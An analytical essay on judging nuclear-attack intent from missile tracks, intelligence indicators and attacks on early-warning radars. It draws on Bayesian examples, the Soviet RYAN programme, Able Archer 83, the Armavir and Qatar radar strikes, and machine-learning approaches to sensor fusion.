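| What is the strike for? | Its size and the pattern of targets | Whether a small strike is meant to disarm, coerce, signal or test |
| Will more follow? | How the missile count has changed so far | What the attacker will decide next |

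A missile flies the same way whether or not its launch was authorised. In March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile crashed in Pakistan, and two days later India said it had fired the missile by accident. Radar could track the missile but could not show that the launch was accidental.

Coordination is better evidence of intent, since forty launches from several bases within a minute almost certainly need a central order. For a single launch, officers have to rely on what they know of the other side's safeguards. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review of how US intelligence had interpreted Soviet behaviour, says that only the top Soviet leaders could release the codes that unlocked strategic missiles. This control made a rogue launch unlikely but could not rule out a technical fault.

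Whether more missiles will follow is the hardest question to answer from launch data, because the attacker may not have decided yet. Other events can give a hint, such as an attack on the satellites that would detect the next wave.

### When two intents fit the same track

Suppose China fires one DF-26 missile at an air base 2,500 kilometres away. According to Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), the DF-26 reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If it flies the same way with both, every radar measurement is equally probable in either case, and Bayes' rule gives:

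odds of a nuclear warhead = prior odds × P(track | nuclear) / P(track | conventional) = prior odds × 1

An analyst who expected 2 percent or 20 percent of such launches to be nuclear still expects the same percentage after the last radar detection. A more precise radar would improve the analyst's prediction of the impact point but would not change that estimate.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Data can distinguish two explanations only if the data are more probable under one than the other. If the probabilities are always equal, more data of the same kind won't help, and how likely each explanation is relative to the other depends entirely on the prior.

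Evidence from outside the track can help. Suppose a convoy from a nuclear storage site visited the launch unit the day before, and such a visit is ten times as likely if the warhead is nuclear than if it is not. The first analyst's estimate rises to 17 percent and the second's to 71 percent. They agree on how strong the convoy evidence is, but their estimates still differ because they started from different priors.

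A slight physical difference between payloads would add little evidence. If the payload's mass made the observed track 1.5 times as likely with a nuclear warhead as without one, the first analyst's 2 percent would become about 3 percent. The attacker could also remove the difference by adding ballast to the lighter payload.

When several missiles are launched, the chance that at least one is nuclear also depends on how the attacker chose their payloads. If each of 20 missiles has a 2 percent chance of being nuclear, that chance is 33 percent if the attacker armed each one independently, but only 2 percent if one order gave all 20 the same type of payload. The tracks would look the same in both cases.

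In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the reverse a false negative. The Carnegie Endowment notes that after a launch, the target country could respond immediately or wait for the detonation to show what the missile carried, though waiting means absorbing the first hit.

According to both sources, misidentification before launch may be more dangerous. If China dispersed nuclear-armed DF-26 launchers and an opponent mistook them for conventional ones, the opponent might unknowingly attack China's nuclear forces.

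Governments can reduce the ambiguity by telling each other what they are doing. Russia notified the United States shortly before it fired an Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, in a non-nuclear strike on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. But an attacker could send a false notification, so its value depends on the sender's credibility.

### Methods for inferring intent

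Air defence software often ranks aircraft by a threat score, a weighted sum of cues such as speed, heading and origin. Suppose an aircraft gets 3 points for flying towards the ship, 2 for leaving an airfield that the military uses and 2 for not answering warnings, and loses 2 each for climbing and for staying in a civilian air corridor. Iran Air Flight 655 would score 3. Two mistakes would triple that to 9. The Vincennes crew wrongly attached a fighter's code to the airliner, which would add 4 points, and it was recorded as descending, which would remove the 2-point deduction for climbing.

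Even with correct data, a threat score measures how dangerous an aircraft could be, not what its pilot intends. In September 1983 a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, with 269 people on board, after it entered prohibited airspace. Either a lost airliner or a spy plane could have followed its track, but Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, quotes the head of KGB foreign intelligence as saying that Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was on a reconnaissance mission.

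Plan recognition compares a sequence of events with a library of possible plans. Suppose that, among single launches, 98 percent are tests, 1.5 percent are demonstrations meant to coerce, and 0.5 percent begin a disarming attack. Suppose also that the launching country gave no notice, which happens with 10 percent of tests, 80 percent of demonstrations and all disarming attacks. The probability of a test then falls to 85 percent, while the probability of a demonstration rises to 10 percent and that of a disarming attack to 4 percent. If no more launches follow within five minutes, a disarming attack becomes less likely. The method can't recognise a plan missing from the library, and here it also needs frequencies for kinds of attack that have never happened.

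Inverse planning replaces the library with a model of how a decision-maker chooses. It assumes that people usually pick actions that serve their goals, and works backwards from the action to the goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β represents how reliably the decision-maker picks the best action. Petrov informally applied the same idea in 1983 when he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles.

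Suppose an attacker can fire 5 or 200 missiles. Firing 5 has a value of 1 for disarming an enemy and 4 for coercion, while firing 200 has a value of 5 for disarming and 2 for coercion. The parameter β measures how consistently a leader chooses the higher-value option. If β is 1, seeing five missiles favours coercion over disarming by 49 to 1. If β is 0.25, which describes a more erratic leader, it favours coercion by only 2.3 to 1. Nobody knows the right β for a leader in a nuclear crisis, and a leader who expects the other side to reason this way can choose an action that misleads it.

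The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested inverse planning in 2009 by comparing its results with the judgments of people watching simple figures move through mazes. The two matched well, but the test measured only agreement with human judgment, and people can be wrong about a foreign government's goals.

Language models can extend these methods to political evidence. Software could turn news reports, speeches and intelligence messages into a record of events, compare it with normal activity, and estimate the probability of an attack. That estimate could serve as the prior, which the missile's track cannot provide.

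*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a review that included interviews with officials and technical experts, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. It also mentions some reported successes, including the company Rhombus Power's predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The ViEWS competition compared models of conflict in Africa.

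All of these concerned conventional wars or insurgencies. Taliban attacks were frequent enough for analysts to check predictions against results within weeks, which is impossible for nuclear attacks. Testing language models on past crises is also difficult, because if a model was trained after a war began, its training data probably includes how the crisis ended.

The review dates from April 2025, and AI has improved greatly since, as its authors expected. Better AI might overcome one obstacle they identified, the difficulty of modelling impulsive or deceptive leaders, but it is less likely to overcome the other, the scarcity of data on rare events.

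### The Soviet attempt to detect a decision for war

The largest known attempt to infer nuclear intent from indicators was a Soviet project called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". It aimed to detect an American decision to attack before any missile was launched. According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a KGB research institute began work on early warning in 1979, and the KGB announced the project internally in May 1981. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, became Soviet leader the following year.

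Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records a KGB general telling his East German counterparts that agents should obtain the enemy's attack documents, or use indicators if they could not. Neither service had an agent close enough to an American president to obtain them, so both relied on indicators.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic signs. Agents were to look for an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials leaving several receptions early at the same time. Military signs included crews stopping routine maintenance at missile silos and submarines hurrying out of port. Instructions the KGB sent to London in 1983 also covered blood bank stocks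 and the movements of church leaders and bankers.

Many of these signs have ordinary explanations. If each of the 292 indicators in the catalogue by 1986 had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a peaceful month, about 15 would appear in an average month. The indicators would also be correlated. A large NATO exercise involves troop flights, extra communications and fully staffed command posts, so it could set off dozens at once. If analysts treated ten of these signs as independent and thought each doubled the odds of an attack, a single exercise would lead them to multiply the odds by 1,024.

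Some indicators were almost certain to appear. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) proposed adding, as indicators, both increases and decreases in travel between West Germany and West Berlin, and an enemy intelligence service keeping to its usual routine when other events should have made it busier. Any of these might mean something in a particular context, but a list on which more, less and unchanged activity can all be signs of attack does little to distinguish war from peace.

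The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, reported that it was covering 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 percent. But it said in the same report that its coverage of the political and military leadership needed more work, and that it had no reliable way to monitor the enemy's strategic nuclear forces.

In Wolf's note, a KGB general warned against being deceived by the large number of indicators and wanted to keep only those an attack would require. But about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might need very few visible preparations. Removing the ambiguous indicators could have left almost none on the list.

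### The computer model and the reports

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes VRYAN, a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The model contained 40,000 weighted military, political and economic elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees supplied it with data, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, reportedly received results every month.

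The model set American power at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. However, the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model.

VRYAN measured relative strength, and its designers assumed that an America with decisive superiority might attack. But in 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. A country seeking such superiority would build many of the same weapons as one planning a first strike, so analysts could not tell the two apart by measuring strength.

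Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that this model was probably separate from RYAN's warning system, and that Western accounts confused the two. The documents that Schaefer and colleagues examined support this view, because they show no sign that the KGB or the Stasi ranked or weighted the warning indicators, whereas VRYAN's elements were weighted.

Reporting incentives may have made the indicators even less informative. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. If an officer would send an alarming report 95 percent of the time whether or not an attack was coming, the report would not change the odds of an attack. Analysts in Moscow who did not allow for this would count every report as new evidence.

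The last KGB chairman, Vadim Bakatin, remembered the opposite problem. He said RYAN consisted largely of regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Both accounts could be true of different years, since the surviving monthly summaries date from 1986 to 1989, when tension was lower.

### Able Archer and the American review

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that during the exercise Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Colom Piella notes that nobody has been able to verify the telegram.

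Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Advisory Board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and concluded in 1990 that the fear of an American first strike had been genuine. In its view, the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

Its main criticism was of American analysts, who had confidently stated in two 1984 intelligence estimates that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The Board thought Soviet behaviour fitted three explanations: propaganda against new American missiles, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of war. It wanted analysts to give each explanation a rough probability and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

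Suppose the probabilities were 50 percent for propaganda, 30 percent for a power struggle and 20 percent for real fear. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do 20 units of harm, and wrongly dismissing either of the others would do 1, the expected harm would be 4 units for dismissing real fear, 0.5 for propaganda and 0.3 for a power struggle. The least likely explanation would therefore deserve the most caution. The officers running Able Archer were cautious and did not respond to the Soviet alert, but the Board said they acted on instinct because nobody had given them guidance.

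Historians still disagree about how dangerous the 1983 crisis was. The National Security Archive (2018) rejects the idea that it was a "non crisis", and The National Interest reports the Board's finding that Warsaw Pact military activity reached unprecedented levels during the exercise. Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983, so it could not have driven Soviet leaders towards a pre-emptive strike. Miles also points out that Russian memoirs treat the Korean airliner as the more dangerous episode.

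Miles's evidence is stronger on RYAN than on the wider scare. Soviet commanders could have feared an attack independently of RYAN, and the alert of their air forces suggests that some did. It is unclear how widely the political leadership shared that fear, because the KGB's archives are still closed.

### Could a machine do better?

Modern software could follow far more indicators than the KGB, which planned a duty unit of two people per shift. It would also be less likely to miss connections between different agencies' reports, if the agencies agreed to provide them. In the early 1980s the FBI noticed that Soviet and Czechoslovak spies were increasingly looking for American war plans, but the Board found that this never reached the wider intelligence community's analysis. No one linked what double agents had learned to the national warning system's list of key indicators, either.

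Software can also record the prior probability it uses. Two officials who disagree about a DF-26 launch could enter priors of 2 percent and 20 percent, compare the results and see that their disagreement came from their priors rather than the missile's track. But an assumption can seem more authoritative than it deserves when it is expressed as a number. The Board suspected that VRYAN appealed to Soviet leaders partly because most of them had trained as engineers.

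The lack of nuclear wars makes any such prior hard to check. If the annual risk had been constant, about 65 years without a nuclear missile attack would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk was below roughly 4.5 percent. Annual risks of one in 50 and one in 50,000 are both consistent with that record. Supporters can reply that the plentiful data on conventional wars and normal peacetime activity are enough to detect unusual behaviour, but such behaviour could mean fear or an exercise. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that AI systems may lack.

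Balakrishnan and colleagues propose collecting better data first, then comparing several models, and eventually building a simulation that runs thousands of times to explore how conflicts start. In the middle stage, analysts would treat the models' results as data points, not finished intelligence. This approach would help find possibilities that analysts have missed. But if the simulation included a wrong assumption about a leader, every run would repeat the error.

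An adversary could also deceive the software by hiding real preparations or staging false ones. Actions that take a lot of resources, such as sending most of a submarine fleet to sea, are harder to fake than a speech or a full car park. False signals can also be accidental. The FBI told the Board that some American double agents had passed on material that could be read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack, and software trained to look for such plans would have wrongly detected them.

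The most dangerous error would be an alarm that provokes the warning signs that seem to confirm it. Suppose one country raises its alert by one unit, the other country's response produces half a unit of new warning signs, and the first country raises its alert by another half unit. If the cycle continues, with each increase half as large as the one before, the total approaches 2 units. If each increase is nine tenths as large as the one before, the total approaches 10, and if each is at least as large, the total grows without limit. Faster software would give people less time to interrupt the cycle.

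A system could reduce this risk by recording its own side's actions and discounting the reactions they were likely to cause. That would require analysts to know what their own forces were doing. In the early 1980s, American bombers flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back just before entering it. According to The National Interest, officials authorised some of these operations orally, and US intelligence was largely unaware of them.

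## Attacks on early-warning satellites and radars as evidence of a nuclear attack

An enemy planning a nuclear first strike has a reason to blind the other side's satellites and radars beforehand, so the loss of a sensor may itself be a warning sign. The loss also makes it harder for officers to find out whether an attack is coming.

### The two effects in numbers

Suppose a warning radar stops working. As in the earlier examples, the probability of a nuclear attack in any half-hour window is 1 in 10 million in peacetime and 1 in 1,000 in a severe crisis. Suppose also that an attacker would disable this radar just before striking 30 percent of the time, and that ordinary faults silence it in 1 window in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives:

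odds of attack = prior odds × P(loss | attack) / P(loss | no attack) = prior odds × 0.3 / 0.001

An unexplained outage therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 300. In peacetime the probability rises to only 1 in 33,000, but in the crisis it rises to 23 percent.

A confirmed conventional strike on the radar rules out a fault, but it could be part of a purely conventional war. If an enemy fighting such a war would hit this radar in 1 window in 100, the strike multiplies the odds of a nuclear attack by 30. Starting from 1 in 1,000, that gives 3 percent, well below the figure for the unexplained outage. In peacetime, the strike would give the higher figure, because there would be no conventional war to explain it.

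The second effect appears when the infrared satellites report a launch. With the error rates used earlier, their report multiplies the odds by 990. If a working radar then tracks a missile, the odds are multiplied by another 990. If it detects nothing when a missile should be in view, they are divided by about 100. A destroyed radar can't provide either result. The table assumes a conventional war and a prior of 1 in 1,000.

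| Radar when the satellites report a launch | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Working, tracks a missile | 1/1,000 × 990 × 990 | 99.9% |
| Working, detects nothing | 1/1,000 × 990 × 0.01 | 1% |
| Destroyed, and officers ignore the loss as evidence | 1/1,000 × 990 | 50% |
| Destroyed, and officers count the loss as evidence | 1/1,000 × 30 × 990 | 97% |
| The same, but satellites misreport a launch in 1 window in 20 | 1/1,000 × 30 × 20 | 37% |

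The working radar would have nearly settled the question either way. Without it, the estimated probability ranges from 37 to 97 percent, depending on guesses about the enemy's habits and the satellites' error rate. The last row is the most realistic for a war in which both sides are firing conventional missiles, because the satellites would detect real plumes that someone could misidentify.

The share of attackers who would begin by striking the sensors, assumed here to be 30 percent, is also unknown. An attacker might leave the sensors alone because striking them would raise the alarm. If the share were only 3 percent, a confirmed strike would multiply the odds of a nuclear attack by 3 instead of 30.

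### Entanglement

The calculation also depends on how often an enemy would hit a warning sensor for reasons other than a nuclear attack. In a conventional war between nuclear powers, this could happen often because the sensors also serve conventional operations. This is one form of entanglement, a term the Carnegie Endowment uses for weapons that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that are mixed together, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces and their command systems. The concern predates the current debate, and the Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important contributions.

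*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) uses American early-warning sensors as its main example. A satellite that detects ICBMs can also detect conventional missiles and alert the defences against them. China or Russia would therefore have strong incentives to attack such sensors in a conventional war. Even a few strikes could impair American monitoring of a nuclear attack, and the United States would not be able to tell from the damage why the sensors had been attacked.

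Acton describes three ways attacks on early-warning satellites and radars could lead to nuclear escalation. In "crisis instability", a country fears losing its nuclear forces unless it uses them first. In "misinterpreted warning", it mistakes a conventional strike on its sensors for preparation for nuclear war. The third, the "damage-limitation window", concerns American plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. American leaders might act early if they thought they were about to lose the sensors and communications needed for such an operation.

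In a preface added after publication, Acton wrote that these operations would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option. This mechanism may be weakening. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) cites an NBC News report that a Pentagon review would give damage limitation less emphasis.

New weapons can give early-warning sensors a role in conventional war that they previously lacked. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that long-range glide weapons would be largely invisible to early-warning radars, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional glide weapons, it would have a new incentive to attack Russian warning satellites, and possibly Chinese ones. Acton adds that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American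 system with fewer backups.

China could be especially exposed if it adopts a plan to launch under attack, as Acton thinks it may. Richter and Tom judge that China's warning posture probably lacks a two-sensor safeguard. If so, losing one type of sensor might leave leaders with no warning or a warning they could not check.

An attacker trying to disarm a major power would want to blind many sensors at nearly the same time, so a strike on a single radar suggests a conventional motive, not preparation for a nuclear first strike. This inference is persuasive an hour after the strike but less so in the first few minutes, when officers do not know whether other sensors are about to fail.

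Leaders can also misread a strike on early-warning sensors without responding with nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* describes American sensors as survivable and redundant, and states that the United States does not rely on launching under attack because its forces can survive a first strike. A president who believed this could wait rather than retaliate at once. The argument is weaker for a country that doubts its forces would survive, and it does not rule out lesser steps, such as raising the alert level, which could frighten the other side.

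### Armavir and Orsk, May 2024

Ukraine's drone attacks on two Russian radar stations were the first prominent test of these arguments. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, dates the first attack to 22 May, though RFE/RL gives 23 May. That attack damaged at least one of two Voronezh-DM radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. The second attack targeted a Voronezh-M radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

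Ukrainian officials gave a conventional military reason for the attacks. One said they were meant to reduce Russia's ability to track Ukrainian military activity in the south, according to a report carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024). An American official replied that the sites had not supported Russia's war.

The dispute over Armavir is partly about whether its radar can detect American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition on Ukraine’s Using*, thinks it could probably detect some of them over Crimea and Kherson. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argues that it could not do so reliably, because the missiles rise no higher than 40 kilometres.

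Central Crimea is about 550 kilometres from Armavir. At that distance, anything above roughly 24 kilometres clears the horizon, but if the radar's beam started two degrees above the horizon, a missile would need to reach about 43 kilometres to be detected. Whether the radar could detect missiles there therefore depends on how low its beam can point. Even on Acton's view, the military benefit of attacking the radar was modest, because it faced south, away from most of Ukraine, and ATACMS had been getting through while it was working.

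The choice to target the Orsk radar is harder to explain. The radar covers the Middle East and western China, and Acton found no direct military benefit in attacking it. When asked about the choice, the Ukrainian official said Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine".

The lost coverage mattered most for missiles from the south. Responsible Statecraft gives the example of a Trident missile fired at Moscow from a submarine in the Indian Ocean, which would take 18 to 19 minutes on a slightly flattened path. Armavir would detect it after about six minutes. Without Armavir, radars at Moscow would detect it after eight or nine minutes and need another minute or two to issue an alert. The article concludes that Russian leaders would then have at most six or seven minutes to decide, although its figures leave seven to ten. With Armavir working, they would have ten to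 twelve minutes.

Russia could not make up for this loss with satellites. According to the article, it had four active warning satellites but needed nine to watch the American ICBM fields continuously, and none of the four watched the oceans. Russia therefore relied on radar alone to detect a submarine attack from the south, even before the drone strikes. Acton thought the strikes probably did little harm because the overall system had enough redundancy, but he also thought Russia had reason to expect more of them.

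Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could see the strikes as evidence of a nuclear attack only if it thought Washington was behind them. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States had known of the operations or even directed them. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of failing to prevent them and warned on 3 June of an "asymmetrical response". American officials privately told Kyiv they were concerned. One told reporters that Russia might think it had become less able to detect a nuclear attack, and stressed that the United States did not intend to launch one.

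No nuclear response followed, and on 6 June Acton wrote that Russia did not yet appear to have responded at all. A year later Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic forces themselves with drones, and again there was no nuclear response. These outcomes count against the idea that any attack on a nuclear-related target brings a country close to nuclear war. They don't rule out a smaller risk. If each such attack had a one in ten chance of causing serious escalation, there would still be an 81 percent chance that neither of two attacks caused it.

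### Radars in the 2026 war with Iran

On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran hit an American-made AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports damage to at least one of the radar's three faces, based on satellite images. Iranian forces also struck a site in Saudi Arabia that had sheltered the radar of a THAAD missile defence battery.

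Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the Qatari radar. Qatar's government, quoted by Army Recognition, said only that a drone had targeted an early-warning radar. Ynet also considers a drone more likely than the missile Iran claimed to have used. Photographs from the ground appeared in April, but The Aviationist (2026) says they do not show whether the radar still works.

The conventional motive is clearer here than at Orsk. The radar helped American and allied forces track ballistic missiles, which Iran was firing at them. Iran had no known nuclear weapons, so the loss of the radar was little evidence of an Iranian nuclear attack. However, a damaged radar can't detect missiles from other countries either.

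Neither the Armavir attack nor the Qatar attack shows what would happen in the situation Acton fears most, in which one nuclear power directly attacks another's sensors. In both cases, the attacker's identity made it unlikely that the strike was part of a nuclear attack.

### What governments have threatened

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, including strikes on American or allied "warning and attack assessment capabilities". The review allowed for a nuclear response to such strikes but did not commit the United States to one.

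The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review left warning systems out of its declaratory policy. But it kept "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter non-nuclear attacks with strategic effect, so a strike on warning satellites could still fall within that range.

As of late 2026, it is unclear whether US declaratory policy still names warning systems. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March that there would be no formal posture review and called the first Trump administration's declaratory policy, which named warning systems, "very good". In August, Colby and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would stay unchanged. If they meant unchanged from the 2022 text, the government no longer names those systems.

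Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), lists conditions for possible nuclear use. One is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The doctrine does not name warning radars, but one could meet that description if Russia planned to launch before enemy warheads arrived. It would fit less well if Russia planned to retaliate afterwards.

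According to Acton, Russian doctrine already contained this condition when the drones struck Armavir, so it was not a reaction to that attack. Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that the 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence, while the 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2024 doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Under that clause, Moscow could hold Washington responsible for a future strike like the one on Armavir without showing that Washington had ordered it.

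The doctrine also lists the receipt of "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch as a condition for nuclear use. Losing a radar makes such data harder to obtain, so the same strike could satisfy one condition while making this one harder to meet.

Acton considers the 2018 American threat disproportionate and likely to be dismissed as bluster. Even a credible threat would make any attack that still occurred stronger evidence of a nuclear attack. Suppose the threat cut conventional attacks on the radar from 1 window in 100 to 1 in 1,000 but did not deter an attacker planning nuclear war. There would be fewer strikes to misread, but each would multiply the estimated odds of a nuclear attack by 300 instead of 30.

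### Outages nobody intended

Sensors also fail for reasons unrelated to enemy action, and the pattern of failure can help identify the cause.

| Cause | What usually goes silent | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Debris collision | One satellite, suddenly | Radars look for fragments or a changed orbit |
| Solar storm | Several satellites, with disturbed radar and radio | Solar observations and reports from civilian satellite operators |
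| Sun directly behind a satellite | One ground station's link, for a few minutes near an equinox | The outage was predictable, and another station may still receive data |
| Jamming | Radars or radio links in one area | Receivers measure the interference and locate its source |
| Cyber intrusion | Anything, or nothing visible | Engineers compare the output with known objects and separate copies of the data |

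These checks take time, and some give ambiguous results. Jamming aimed at conventional forces may accidentally affect a warning system's links. A solar storm can explain an outage, but an enemy could still have taken advantage of it.

Cyber intrusion is the hardest to interpret. Acton warns that a country could mistake espionage against its warning system for a destructive attack. Both require access to the system, so engineers who find an intruder may not be able to tell whether the aim is to copy data or to disable the system later.

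According to a Russian analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the control systems of strategic forces are well isolated, but the radio links to warning satellites are more vulnerable. Someone who interfered with those links could blind the system or create a false warning. The worst combination would be a silent radar and a false launch report with the same hidden cause, because officers who treated the two as independent evidence would arrive at a figure close to the 97 percent in the first table.

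### What a fused estimate should show

Fusion software has to distinguish a sensor that detected nothing from one that sent no data. A program that stored both as "zero detections" would count the destruction of a radar as strong evidence that no attack was coming.

Routine observations help to distinguish a sensor that detects no missiles because there are none from one that has stopped working. Warning radars constantly track catalogued satellites, so a radar that stops reporting those as well has probably stopped working. Operators can check infrared satellites in a similar way against known heat sources on the ground, such as gas flares.

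The software should also count each loss only once. If it multiplied the odds by 30 in every half-hour window while the radar stayed broken, the combined factor after two hours would be 810,000. The loss should count for less as time passes, because an attacker who blinds a radar wants to strike before the other side adapts. If 90 percent of such attacks would begin within an hour of the loss, an hour without one would reduce the original factor of 30 to 3.

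When all sensors of one type stop reporting, more data from the remaining type cannot restore dual phenomenology. The display should therefore read "second sensor type unavailable" instead of "unconfirmed", which could also mean that a working sensor had detected nothing.

The software should also keep the outage separate from the launch evidence. Otherwise a broken radar and one false satellite report might be mistaken for a confirmed attack, as they could have been under the NORAD practice that Blair described. In the wartime example, the software could show a 50 percent probability of attack from the launch report alone and 97 percent with the loss included, and state the assumption about enemy behaviour that explains the difference.

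Finally, officers need to know when another sensor could next detect the missile. In the Indian Ocean example, with Armavir out of action, the missile would still be below the Moscow radars' horizon after seven minutes, so an empty screen there would be no evidence either way. An empty screen after ten minutes would be strong evidence that the report was false.

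## Proposals to fuse sensor data with machine learning

In learned fusion, a computer derives the rule for combining sensor data from examples. In the methods described so far, engineers choose the rule themselves. They might decide, for example, that an infrared report multiplies the odds of an attack by 990.

A machine learning model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples with known answers, such as recorded tracks labelled "missile" or "not a missile". The model gives each track a score p between 0 and 1, and the computer measures how wrong the score is. A common measure, log loss, is −ln p if the object was a missile and −ln(1 − p) if it wasn't. For a track that wasn't a missile, a score of 0.97 gives a loss of 3.5, while a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9. The computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the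 average loss, then repeats this many times.

Machine learning can find patterns that no engineer thought to look for, but a learned model may fail on a missile that looks unlike anything in its training data. A Kalman filter can follow an unfamiliar missile once it is coasting, because gravity acts on every missile in the same way.

### Three places to join the data

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a plume over a missile field two minutes after launch. Eight minutes after launch, a radar starts a track that leads back to the same field. A learned model could combine the two detections at the start, middle or end of its processing.

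Early fusion combines the raw data and gives them to a single model. In *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) built such a system to detect drones. Their detection software expected three channels, so they replaced the blue channel of each colour image with infrared data. The colour and infrared images had to line up so that each pixel showed the same point in both.

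Early fusion suits two cameras side by side much better than it suits missile warning, because the satellite and radar data would not line up. The two sensors measure from different places, and the missile's engines have stopped by minute 8, so there is no plume left to compare with the radar echoes. Engineers would have to store the infrared data and convert both data sets to a common map before combining them.

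The early-fusion model would produce a result such as "missile, 97%", which does not show how much the radar contributed. If the system had stored the raw data, analysts could blank out the radar data and run the model again. But the new score would mean little unless the training had included examples without radar data.

Midway fusion gives each sensor its own branch of the model. The infrared branch turns the plume data into a list of numbers called features, and the radar branch does the same with the echoes. The model then joins the two lists and processes them together. The data no longer have to match pixel by pixel, but features have no fixed meaning, so an officer could not read the two lists as separate reports. Engineers can add an output to each branch to show the result from that sensor's data alone.

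Late fusion uses a complete model for each sensor and combines the models' outputs. Suppose the infrared model scores an object at 0.90 and the radar model scores it at 0.95. If these are calibrated probabilities, each based on even prior odds, and the sensors' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 × 19, or 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4 percent. Averaging the scores gives 0.925, which is lower than the radar score even though the infrared data supported the same classification.

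De Zan and colleagues describe a late-fusion method that averages the positions from two detectors, giving more weight to the one with higher confidence. This could cause errors in missile warning, because confidence that an object exists is different from precision in locating it. A satellite might detect a plume unmistakably but locate it poorly. A Kalman filter would allow for that imprecision.

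| Form | What the model joins | Where provenance survives |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Infrared pixels and radar echoes | In the stored raw data |
| Midway | Features from an infrared branch and a radar branch | Up to the join, or further if each branch has its own output |
| Late | One verdict from each sensor | All the way to the display, if it shows both verdicts |

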